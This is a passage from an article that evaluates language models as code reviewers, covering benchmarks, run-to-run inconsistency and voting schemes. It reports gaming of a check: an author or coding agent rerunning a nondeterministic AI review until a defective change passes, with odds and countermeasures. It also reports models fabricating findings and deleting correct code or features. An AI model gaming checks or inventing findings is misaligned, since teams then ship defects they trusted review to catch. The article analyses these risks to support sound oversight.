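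The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the change was bad and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, but a low score can be misleading when bad changes are rare. If 2 changes in 1,000 are bad, a check that gives every change a risk of 0.2 percent is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.002, yet it can't distinguish bad changes from good ones. A team should compare its reviewer's score with the score of that constant guess, and also measure how well the reviewer ranks changes by risk.

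Calibration is also less precise when bad changes are rare. With only 10 bad changes in a group, the observed rate is uncertain by about a third in either direction. A team with few incidents may have to calibrate against reverts, which are more common but a less reliable sign of a defect. Teams should also recalibrate whenever they change the model or the prompt.

Scores from fine-tuned models need calibrating too. Because incidents were rare, Abreu and colleagues rebalanced their training data to five harmless changes for each harmful one, which made the share of harmful changes about 100 times the real one. A model that learned that mix perfectly would give a score of 0.5 to a change with a real risk of less than 1 percent. Meta mostly avoids this problem by using percentiles, for example by letting only the safest 20 percent of changes through a gate, which only requires the score to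 rank changes correctly.

### Which method suits which team

None of these studies compares all three methods on the same changes, so the limits in this table are rough.

| Outcome history | Volume | Need for reasons | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand or more incidents traced to changes | Thousands of changes a day | Low; the score only decides what to hold back or review first | Fine-tuned model |
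| 100 to 200 confirmed bad changes | Hundreds or thousands a week, in several languages | Moderate; the features show what was unusual about a change | Model-extracted features and a trained classifier |
| Little or none | Up to a few hundred a week | High; the author must know what to fix | Prompted reviewer with severity categories and a verification step |
| Little or none | Thousands a week | High for the riskiest changes | Cheap prompted reviewer for most changes, and a thorough one for those above a floor |
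| None, for an open-source project | Too many to read closely | Low | DRS-OSS, after a test on the project's own past changes |

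## What a model can catch that rules miss

A model that reads the code can tell edits that change what a program does, such as reversing a comparison, from edits that don't, such as renaming a variable. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line edit to a production service that looked routine but would have broken authentication. The company's review tool marked the edit critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

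Logic errors also turn up in files that no path rule covers, such as a helper that formats dates. Models report many of these local errors. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents audit 20 repositories and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Wrong arithmetic, wrong comparisons and similar errors made up 19 percent of the agents' findings but only 10 percent of the maintainers' fixes.

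A model can also compare an edit with its stated purpose. A change titled "simplify query helper" should shorten the code without changing its results, so deleting a filter doesn't fit the title.

Other edits look correct on their own but break code elsewhere. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly code. After one change, a function expected tables to be numbered differently, but a caller outside the diff still used the old numbers and could reach the wrong table. A reviewer has to check the function's callers to see this.

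A model can also catch tests that check the wrong thing. A rule can detect that a test changed, and a coverage report can show that the test ran the new lines, but the test may still pass when the code is wrong. Suppose the test for the query change stores records for only one customer and then searches for them. It passes with or without the filter. A model that reads the test can notice that it needs records for a second customer.

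### The query change and the rename under review

The deleted filter in the query change could still be harmless, so the reviewer has four things to look up:

1. **Whether the filter has moved.** It searches the added lines and the rest of the helper for an equivalent condition.
2. **Whether the callers filter for themselves.** It finds every function that calls the helper and reads each one.
3. **Whether the database enforces the limit.** Some databases can restrict each connection to one customer's rows, and the migrations may contain such a policy.
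4. **Whether any test uses two customers.** If none does and the reviewer can run code, it can write one and see whose records come back.

One unprotected caller is enough for the reviewer to identify the search page that leaks, describe a request that triggers the leak, and rate the change critical.

Clearing the rename is harder in one respect, because a single overlooked use can break the program. The reviewer must first confirm that the 1,200 changed lines differ only in the name. A short script can do this better than reading, by restoring the old name and checking that the result matches the original files. The reviewer then searches the whole repository for the old name, including configuration files and text strings, since some programs look up functions by name while running. It also checks that nothing else already uses the new name. If other repositories call the function, the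 reviewer may be unable to check them.

Models are good at finding defects that are visible in the code alone, such as a renamed function whose callers still use the old name. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), three Claude models reviewed and repaired pull requests with planted defects, and they repaired defects of this kind in 44 of 45 runs. They were much worse at leaving sound changes alone. When told to review five correct pull requests and fix any problems, they edited or deleted code in 66 of 75 runs. A plain request for a risk rating might cause fewer false alarms, because an instruction to fix problems implies that there are some. Even so, a team shouldn't count on a model to recognize that a rename is harmless.

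### Agreement with human reviewers

Kumar's SWE-PRBench tests whether models raise the same issues as people. It contains 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source projects, mostly in Python, each with at least two substantive comments by human reviewers. Kumar excluded pull requests in which AI tools had written more than 30 percent of the comments. In 232 of the 350, the issue is visible in the changed lines. In 75 it depends on other code in the same file, and in 43 it may lie in files that use the changed code.

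Eight models reviewed a sample of 100. A judge model, GPT-5.2, labelled each of their comments as confirmed (a human had raised the same problem), plausible (true, but no human had raised it) or fabricated. The scoring program then paired model comments with human comments one to one, so no model got credit twice for the same issue.

Given only the diff and a summary, the models found between 21 and 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The paper's abstract gives the lower end as 15 percent, but its results table doesn't support that. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3 each found about 30 percent. Across all the prompts, the models fabricated 19 to 42 percent of their comments.

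Added context mostly hurt performance on issues that depend on surrounding code, which it was supposed to help with. Sonnet 4.6's overall score on those issues dropped from 0.22 to 0.10 when the prompt included notes on how the code runs, while its score on issues visible in the diff barely changed. Kumar attributes the drop to diluted attention. But the longest prompt was only about 2,500 tokens, a few pages of text, so the result is weak evidence about agents that look up callers for themselves.

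The evidence for the judge's reliability is thin. Kumar compared 30 of its labels with labels assigned blind from the written criteria, and 25 (83 percent) agreed. With three equally common labels, that gives a Cohen's κ of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 93 percent. A second judge model agreed with the first on 79 percent of 127 comments. A judge of this quality can separate a model that finds 30 percent of issues from one that finds 70 percent, but it can't rank the four leading models.

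Human review comments are also a doubtful measure, because reviewers raise matters of taste and overlook real bugs. A model can therefore score badly and still be useful. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show how much a second human reviewer would have found.

### Detection of confirmed bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a reviewing agent on confirmed bugs instead of comments. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. A human reviewer pointed out half of the bugs, and the code's author then fixed them. The other half got past review and needed a later repair. The agent receives the pull request and the repository as they stood at the time, without being told that there is a bug. Three judge models decide by majority whether any of the agent's top five findings describes the known bug.

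| Model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that human reviewers let through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.7% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

The bugs in the right-hand column matter most for a second opinion because they had already passed the existing checks. Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of them, and its reviews cost about $3 on average across all the tasks. Progress has been fast, since Opus 4.6 was a leading model in February 2026. But better models don't explain the whole improvement, because the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Haiku 4.5 found 31 percent of the issues in SWE-PRBench and 43 percent of the bugs in the left-hand column here.

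These figures measure only recall. Every task contains a bug, and Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, but the researchers did not count how many of the other findings were wrong. Without that count, we can't calculate precision or Youden's J.

The CRBugBench results don't support dropping human reviewers yet, although *The End of Code Review (2026)* argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost and that having humans review AI code is a dead end. Humans and Opus 5 together caught 82 percent of all the bugs, compared with 72 percent for Opus 5 alone. A fifth of the bugs that humans had caught were missing from Opus 5's top five findings. Humans were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and agents at spotting severe bugs.

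With other factors equal, the odds of catching a bug fell by about 40 percent for each standard deviation increase in the size of the change, measured on a logarithmic scale. A reviewer that catches 70 percent of bugs in changes of average size would catch about 58 percent in changes one standard deviation larger. A clean review of the rename is therefore weaker evidence that the code is safe than a clean review of a six-line edit, so a team has some reason to keep size in its rule score.

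Whether a bug was visible in the diff mattered even more, with visible bugs having 2.6 times the odds of being caught. Performance was up to 25.5 percent lower on 800 other tasks from two large private codebases, where 23 percent of bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46 percent in the public projects. That difference in visibility explained only a fifth of the gap. Models may also have done better on the public projects because they had seen them in training, although *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) suggests that remembering a project doesn't help much. In its experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted wrong patches to the Django web framework more often when it could fully recall the correct fix.

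### The right file and the wrong reason

When reviewers miss a bug, they have usually looked at the code that contains it. In 96 percent of the CRBugBench runs, the agent opened the file with the defect. It reported something about that file in 80 percent of runs, but described the bug in only 56 percent.

Some of these failures occurred because the models accepted the author's explanation of the code. In one task from Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was meant to do. So a description can help a model detect an edit that doesn't fit the task, but it can also make the model miss one.

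SecPRBench, the benchmark in the paper with the Wasmtime case, shows the same pattern for security flaws. It contains 265 changes that introduced real vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each of the eight models tested found between 32.5 and 78.1 percent of the flaws, and all eight missed 23 of them. In 68 percent of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation.

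A wrong explanation can still send a flawed change to a person, but it is a poor basis for a risk rating because models often flag repaired code too. When Yang and colleagues gave the models a repaired version of each change, the models again reported something in the same files in about three-quarters of the reviews. By a rough calculation from their results, a check that counted any finding in the right file would flag 88 percent of the flawed changes and 75 percent of the repaired ones, giving a Youden's J of about 0.13, not far above chance. The real figure could be higher, since some repaired changes may contain other bugs. A team that turns findings into a risk level should therefore require a specific cause and consequence, and should give little weight to a vague warning about a sensitive file.

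### Anthropic's figures for its own code

Anthropic runs its Code Review service on nearly all of its own pull requests. In March 2026 it reported that the share with substantive review comments had risen from 16 to 54 percent. The service found issues in 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31 percent of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect.

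The last figure counts a finding as wrong only if an engineer marked it wrong, so it doesn't establish a precision of over 99 percent. Measuring precision would require someone to check every finding. Engineers may ignore a doubtful comment, or make a harmless edit to satisfy it. If they marked only one in ten of the wrong findings, a rate just under 1 percent would mean that nearly 10 percent of all findings were wrong. A finding can also be correct but trivial. The figure doesn't measure recall either, because engineers can't mark a bug that the service never reported.

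The rise to 54 percent is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The service writes review comments itself, so the figure would have risen even if those comments were poor.

Severity is a better basis for a risk rating than the number of findings. If any finding raised a pull request to high risk, 84 percent of large pull requests would be rated high risk, and the second opinion would mostly repeat the size rule. Small pull requests drew more findings per changed line, at over 10 per 1,000 lines compared with fewer than 7.5 for large ones.

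Bugs that did real damage are a more informative test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concludes from a retrospective analysis that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had reached production despite the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would be a substantial gain.

Anthropic's account, however, is only a few sentences long and doesn't give the number of incidents, the model, or the standard for counting a bug as caught. A judge who already knows the cause of an incident may also accept a vague comment as a match. Most importantly, Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless changes the same review would have flagged. Without a false alarm rate, its result can't be compared with Meta's, where holding back a tenth of all changes based on the best trained score caught 42 percent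 of incidents.

Anthropic probably has better data. A member of its product team told O'Reilly that they plot the thoroughness of a review against the number of bugs it finds, but the March announcement doesn't include that curve. Anthropic's guide, *AI in the PR review loop*, advises customers to compare the defects they catch before a merge with those that reach production.

### Models and static analysers on the same code

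A model can easily outperform size and path rules, but static analysers are harder to beat. They examine code without running it, and many can trace data from an input to a dangerous operation. However, they still rely on rules, and *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) notes that they usually recognise only predefined defect patterns.

The most detailed comparison is *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Snyk Code, a commercial static analyser, and Claude Code's security review with Opus 5 on 20 web applications containing 108 known vulnerabilities. A finding counted only if it identified the right type of vulnerability and placed it within two lines of its actual location.

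| | Snyk Code found it | Snyk Code missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code found it | 73 | 12 |
| Claude Code missed it | 16 | 7 |

The analyser found 89 vulnerabilities and the model found 85, a difference that could be due to chance. The 12 that only the model found included missing authorisation checks, and 7 of the 12 involved data flowing through more than one file. The 16 that only the analyser found were mostly within single files. Together they found 101, as many as all seven comparable tools in the study combined. An earlier version of the benchmark, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), also found that the two kinds of tool missed different vulnerabilities.

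The model missed some vulnerabilities because of its instructions. Claude Code's security review leaves out one class of vulnerability and reports two others only at very high confidence. In those three classes the model found 9 of 20 vulnerabilities and the analyser found 18. When Tal and colleagues replaced the built-in instructions with a general audit prompt, the same model found 16. Lists of things to ignore, which Cloudflare values for reducing noise, can evidently hide real defects too.

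The analyser was also faster, scanning all 20 applications in 8 minutes, while the comparable AI tools took 2.4 to 8.9 hours. All the researchers work for Snyk, which sells the analyser, and they planted some of the vulnerabilities with the help of AI models. They also tested whole applications, where a reviewer has no diff to focus on.

Wynter's test is closer to everyday review because it used pull requests. Nine free static tools, on their standard settings, found 8 of the 31 planted defects. The Rust compiler and its companion checker found 6 of those 8, mainly because the code no longer compiled. These defects overlap with the ones models catch best, so a team should run the compiler before it pays for a model to look for broken calls.

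Results are mixed for code design, as opposed to bugs. In *Beyond Strict Rules* (2026), models did better than static tools on some signs of poor design, such as a function that mostly uses another class's data. Both did badly on others, including designs where one small change forces edits in many places.

### What both miss

The other 23 defects in Wynter's test broke project-specific rules, such as a ban on console output in service code or a requirement that every new command come with a test. The free tools found none of them. The models, working alone, repaired the defect in 43 percent of runs that involved a broken convention and 27 percent of those that involved a broken architecture rule. They may have detected more defects than they repaired, since Claude Fable 5.1 deleted the new feature in 24 of its 45 runs on architecture rules, which removes the defect along with the feature.

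A commercial checker found all 31 defects, but Wynter's company sells it, and it already had each project's rules, including the types Wynter had broken on purpose. The result shows that a program can enforce such a rule once somebody has written it down. Until then, neither the analyser nor the model has the rule to work from.

Unwritten requirements also include what users need, which the code doesn't record. The agents in the PROBE audits recovered at most 21 percent of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, even though a panel of judge models accepted about 85 percent of the agents' findings as real bugs. Maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of input, such as a missing branch for a format the software was supposed to support. Paina and colleagues suggest that people find such bugs when the software visibly fails or doesn't work as documented.

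Some behaviour appears only in production. A database migration may finish instantly on a test table but lock a table of 500 million rows for an hour, and the repository usually doesn't record how many rows the production table has. Running the code can bring a review closer to production conditions. In one CRBugBench task, Opus 5 fetched old web pages, ran a video downloader's new code on them, and showed that it worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tried. But agents rarely test this thoroughly, and running code made up only 8 percent of their steps. A test machine also lacks the traffic and data of the live service.

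Other facts are kept outside the repository, in a contract, a cloud console or a colleague's memory. Whether the query change is safe could depend on one of them. If an administrator has set the production database to show each connection only one customer's rows, the deleted filter was redundant and the edit is safe. If that setting isn't in the repository, neither the rules nor the model can find it, and the reviewer has to ask the author.

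## Whether the model gives the same answer twice

A model reviewer may rate the same change high risk in one run and low risk in the next, even when the repository contains everything a reviewer needs, whereas a rule score stays the same between runs. This inconsistency matters most when the rating decides whether a change can merge, because an author who dislikes the result can run the check again.

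A model's verdict on a code change can differ when the model runs again on exactly the same prompt and code, or when someone rewords the prompt or rewrites the code without altering the meaning. A new version of the model can also give a different verdict from the old one.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token.

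The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same request can therefore give slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

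Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

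A team that runs its own model can use deterministic inference software if it accepts slower reviews. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average slowdown at about 34 percent. A team that uses a commercial service has less control. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature.

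Small differences have more chances to grow in longer answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 percentage points for one model that reasons at length before answering and under 2 points for a model of similar size that answers more directly. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

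Agents that choose which files to open probably vary more, because an early difference can change the evidence they see as well as the wording of their answer. In one review of the query change, an agent may search for the helper's callers and find the search page that leaks data. In another, it may open the tests first and stop after seeing them pass. If each of 30 steps had a 1 percent chance of going differently, 26 percent of runs would differ in at least one step (1 − 0.99³⁰). Choosing the files by fixed rules, as the review tool OpenCodeReview does, removes this source of variation but not the others.

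A model can word its answer differently and still reach the same verdict. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the same code per experiment at temperature 0. The versions differed in details such as variable names and comments, but all were correct. A team should therefore compare the verdicts and ignore differences in phrasing.

### How to measure the flip rate

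The flip rate is the share of changes whose verdict differs between one run and another. With more than two runs, a team can average over every pair of runs. If a check flags a change in k of n runs, then k(n − k) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs disagree. Suppose a team runs a reviewer five times on each of 100 past changes, with these invented results:

| Runs that flagged the change | Changes | Pairs of runs that disagree |
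|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 85 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 or 4 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 2 or 3 | 5 | 6 of 10 |

The flip rate is (10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6) / 100, or 7 percent. In the same data, 15 percent of the changes got more than one verdict, and 4 percent of all runs gave a verdict that differed from the majority for their change. Studies use "flip rate" for more than one of these figures, so a rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

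*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used the average over pairs. Four models compared answers to general questions ten times each, at temperature 0 and with the model version fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13 percent on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 5 and 10 percent depending on the benchmark. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports 2 to 9 percent for leading models. But a low flip rate doesn't make a model a good reviewer. Haiku 4.5 found the fewest bugs of the five models compared on CRBugBench.

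Flip rates may be higher for pull requests. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used Qwen3 32B, an open model, to judge whether pull requests contained suitable tests and other evidence for their changes. The model judged each of 19 pull requests three times at temperature 0. The overall score was the same all three times for only 5 pull requests, and it varied by at least a full point for 10. In a separate comparison, the model's judgements of individual items changed in 26 to 39 percent of reruns, while the one item decided by a fixed rule never changed.

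That rule was repeatable, but it agreed with the human reference labels on only 11 of 25 pull requests. The two human raters also agreed poorly with each other, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate the rule was.

Most flips come from close calls. If a check flags a change with probability p in each run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Suppose a change needs a score of at least 8 to pass, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of half a point:

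| Average score of the change | Chance of scoring below 8 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 8.5 | 16% | 27% |
| 9.0 | 2% | 4% |
| 9.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Ayyagari found this concentration in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of about 5 percent, but among the items where its verdict ever changed, about 40 percent of pairs of runs disagreed. A low overall rate can just mean that most code changes in the test were easy, so a team should also measure the flip rate for code changes near its threshold.

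Totals can also stay about the same when individual verdicts change. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed verdicts between runs but put the same models in the top five every time, because the changes largely cancelled out. Similarly, a reviewer can have a recall of 70 percent in every test and still catch different defects each time.

In a test like this, the team should turn off any cache that returns stored answers, since it would make the model look more consistent than it is. The team should also count crashed runs separately and calculate one flip rate for defective changes and another for sound ones, because a flip on a defective change can let the defect through.

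### Which findings recur

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* measured how often individual findings recur. In June 2026, Snyk's researchers had five configurations of Claude models search ten small JavaScript applications for vulnerabilities, five times each with the same prompt. They compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code, the company's static analyser, which gives the same output every time.

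Of the 158 model findings that matched the analyser's, 134 (85 percent) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 22 (14 percent) appeared in all five, and 80 appeared just once. The configurations differed widely:

| Configuration | Matched findings that recurred in all five runs | Unmatched findings | Unmatched findings seen only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium effort | 100% | 5 | 0% |
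| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 96% | 6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 74% | 36 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 81% | 60 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 81% | 54 | 46% |

Opus 4.7 was the newest model in the test and cost 5.7 times as much per run as Opus 4.6 at medium effort, but its findings were less repeatable. A team can't assume that a newer model will give more consistent reviews.

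Whether a finding recurs across runs is a useful clue to whether it deserves attention. Of the 156 findings that appeared in every run, 86 percent matched the analyser's, compared with 15 percent of the 163 that appeared in only some runs.

But Snyk sells the analyser that served as the reference, and an unmatched finding isn't necessarily false. In one application, all 25 model runs reported a database deletion that put an unchecked ID into the query. Snyk Code hadn't reported it, and the researchers think the models were probably right. In another application, all 25 runs wrongly reported the same kind of flaw in a function that prints the query without sending it to a database.

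The researchers' counting method may also exaggerate the contrast. They matched a model's finding to the reference if the model named the right type of vulnerability, regardless of the location it gave. They counted an unmatched finding as recurring only if the model gave the same file and line each time.

A repeatable review can still be incomplete. On the largest application, Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same score in all five runs, and each time it missed every flaw in the reference set that let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder.

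### Merging several reviews

Problems in ordinary pull requests recur much less reliably than familiar vulnerabilities. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Half needed changes, about 950 in total, and the other half had no known problems worth raising. Of the 16 models tested with the best review tool, GPT-5 found the largest share of the needed changes, at 36 percent. It found 65 percent of those that affected how the software behaves, but only 15 percent of what it reported matched a needed change. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 percent of the needed changes, and 17 percent of what it reported matched one.

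When one model reviewed the pull requests five times, only 27 of the needed changes turned up in every run. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the lowest recall of the commercial models, found about 130 in a single run. Much of the variation between runs may arise because about two-thirds of the needed changes concerned issues such as structure and maintainability, on which human reviewers also differ. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

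If each run finds different problems, combining runs should find more of them. Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten reviews of each pull request and then merge them into one, dropping points it judged wrong. Recall rose from 14 to 30 percent, and F1 rose from 0.15 to 0.22. These figures imply that precision stayed at about 17 percent, so the merged review identified about twice as many real problems but also raised about twice as many false alarms.

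Five reviews gave most of the benefit, with an F1 of 0.20. They cost $0.0037 per pull request, less than the $0.0059 for one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose F1 was 0.19. But the cost rises in proportion to the number of reviews, so five reviews by Anthropic's commercial service, at an average of about $20 each, would cost about $100. The added delay is small, because the reviews can run at the same time and merging ten of them took 24 seconds.

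### How wording shifts the verdict

Rewording a prompt can change a verdict that is stable from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose between pairs of good answers. For ten of the questions, Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and ran each prompt 20 times. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 25 percent of cases. Some of those majorities may have been narrow, because the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality.

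The prompt can also affect how repeatable the answers are. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) asked models whether two pieces of code did the same thing. For two open models, the share of consistent answers differed by more than 40 percentage points between prompts. Changing the temperature generally changed that share by less than 8 points.

The way code is written can also change a model's answer. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) tested five tools that revise code in response to review comments. Rewriting the code without changing its behaviour reduced the tools' consistency by up to 45 percent. Edits in or near the lines under discussion had the largest effect.

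A more demanding prompt can push verdicts in one direction. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen gave five models over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirements. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix. This table shows how often four of the models rejected correct code from HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks:

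| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |

GPT-4o accepted 2.4 percent of the buggy solutions when it gave only a verdict, and none under the longer prompts. But under those prompts it rejected so much more correct code that Youden's J fell from 0.71 to 0.27. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly less correct code when asked for an explanation. The smaller differences may not mean much, since the paper gives Claude's rate under the longest prompt as 36 percent in one place and 46 percent in another.

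Nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code described a logic error that wasn't there, and another 14 percent cited a requirement that didn't exist. The tasks are much simpler than real pull requests, and most of the models are old, but the newer Claude models in Wynter's test also flagged problems in correct code.

Jin and Chen reduced these false alarms by testing each proposed fix. They overruled a rejection if the original code and the fix both passed the tests and gave the same outputs. Across the five models, the average rejection rate for correct HumanEval solutions fell from 55 to 16 percent, but the models also accepted slightly more of the buggy code. The method depends on good tests. If the only test of the query change used a single customer, the method would overrule a correct objection.

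### What repeated runs and voting can do

Suppose a reviewer passes a particular defective change in 20 percent of runs. An author who can run the check up to five times and keep any pass has a 67 percent chance of getting the change through (1 − 0.8⁵). A coding agent told to make all checks pass may routinely rerun failed ones without acting in bad faith.

A team can instead run the reviewer three times and take the majority verdict. The defective change then passes if two or three of the runs pass it:

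3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

A majority vote of three runs cuts the chance of a miss from 20 to about 10 percent, and a majority vote of five cuts it to about 6 percent. Reruns are still unsafe, because an author who can repeat the three-run vote five times has a 42 percent chance of at least one pass.

Voting makes the more common verdict more likely to win, whether or not it is right. If the reviewer passes a defective change in 80 percent of runs, a majority vote over three runs will pass it about 90 percent of the time. If the reviewer overlooks the same unprotected caller in every run, voting will not catch the defect.

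How much voting helps therefore depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose 100 defective changes pass review 20 percent of the time on average. If each has a 20 percent chance of passing, a majority vote of three runs lets about 10 through. If 20 always pass and the other 80 never do, the vote lets 20 through, the same as a single run. Single-run recall is 80 percent in both cases, but the flip rate is 32 percent in the first and zero in the second. A team can therefore measure the flip rate on known defects to judge whether voting is worth the extra runs.

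Majority voting can make verdicts only slightly more consistent. When Dautovi and Wu took the majority of three runs, the rate at which verdicts changed fell only from 21.1 to 17.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. If every item had been equally unsteady, the rate would have fallen to about 8 percent, so much of the variation probably came from items on which the model was almost evenly split, where voting barely helps. Yagubyan found that it took an average of 11 runs to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of 50 runs.

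A stricter rule is to flag a change if any of three runs flags it. The defective change above would then pass only 0.8 percent of the time. But a sound change that the reviewer flags in 10 percent of runs would be flagged 27 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent under majority voting. The stricter rule makes sense for code such as payments, where a missed defect costs far more than an extra human review.

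Detecting a mistake that the model makes every time requires evidence other than its repeated answers, such as a test, a static analyser or another model that doesn't make the same mistake.

### Fixing the version, the questions and the verdict

**Pinned versions.** Pinning means requesting a specific version of a model rather than whichever one the provider currently offers under a general name. It prevents the reviewer from changing without notice. When Ayyagari had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 rank ten models on the same benchmark, they ordered about 5 of the 45 pairs differently. Pinning doesn't stop variation between runs, since the flip rates on that benchmark were still 5.2 and 3.6 percent. Pinned versions also expire. The provider retired an older Gemini model during the study, before Ayyagari could make a planned comparison. A team should therefore keep a set of past changes with known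 outcomes and test the old and new versions on it before switching.

**Fixed rubrics.** A rubric with fixed questions and a written definition for each answer prevents differences caused by rewording. Answers still vary somewhat between runs, as they did in reruns of VeeReview, which also used a fixed rubric. If a program can answer a question, such as whether the change includes a test, the team should use the program, because its answer will be the same every time. Any bias in the rubric's wording affects every review, so the team should compare several wordings on known good and bad changes before choosing one.

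If a team stores the first verdict for each exact version of the code and allows a rerun only when the review crashed, developers gain nothing by resubmitting the same code. The defective change in the example then has a 20 percent chance of passing instead of 67 percent. The record should include the model version, the prompt and the findings, because the verdict may be impossible to reproduce later.

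An author can still get a fresh verdict by making a trivial edit, such as renaming a variable, which creates a new version of the code. To prevent this, the team can keep each finding open across versions until the author fixes the problem or a reviewer dismisses the finding with a reason.

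## Whether one model can catch another model's mistakes

A model can review its own code (self-review) or code that another model wrote (cross-model review). If a model makes the same mistake in every run, running it again won't catch the mistake, but a different model might. A cross-model reviewer is worth adding if it catches mistakes that self-review would miss.

When AI products review pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, they mostly review their own work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent pull requests in public projects between January 2024 and April 2026. AI products had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8 percent. The product that wrote the code reviewed 208,145, and a different product reviewed 45,269 (4,773 got both kinds of review). The practice grew from about 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025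 to over 80,000 in the third.

The split probably reflects how companies package their tools more than which reviewer works best. Among Copilot's pull requests with an AI review, Copilot had reviewed 96 percent itself. The figure was 54 percent for OpenAI Codex and under 1 percent for Claude Code. Copilot also left more comments on its own pull requests than on those of other products (2.35 against 1.49 on average), so it wasn't simply approving them. But the two groups may have differed in size and difficulty, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't check whether any comment was right. They also compared products rather than models, and two products can run the same model, so in some of the 45,269 a model may have reviewed its own code.

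### The shared-error argument

The case against having AI review AI code has three steps:

1. The author and the reviewer learned from similar data, so they tend to get the same things wrong.
2. The reviewer sees only the code and has no independent statement of what the code should do.
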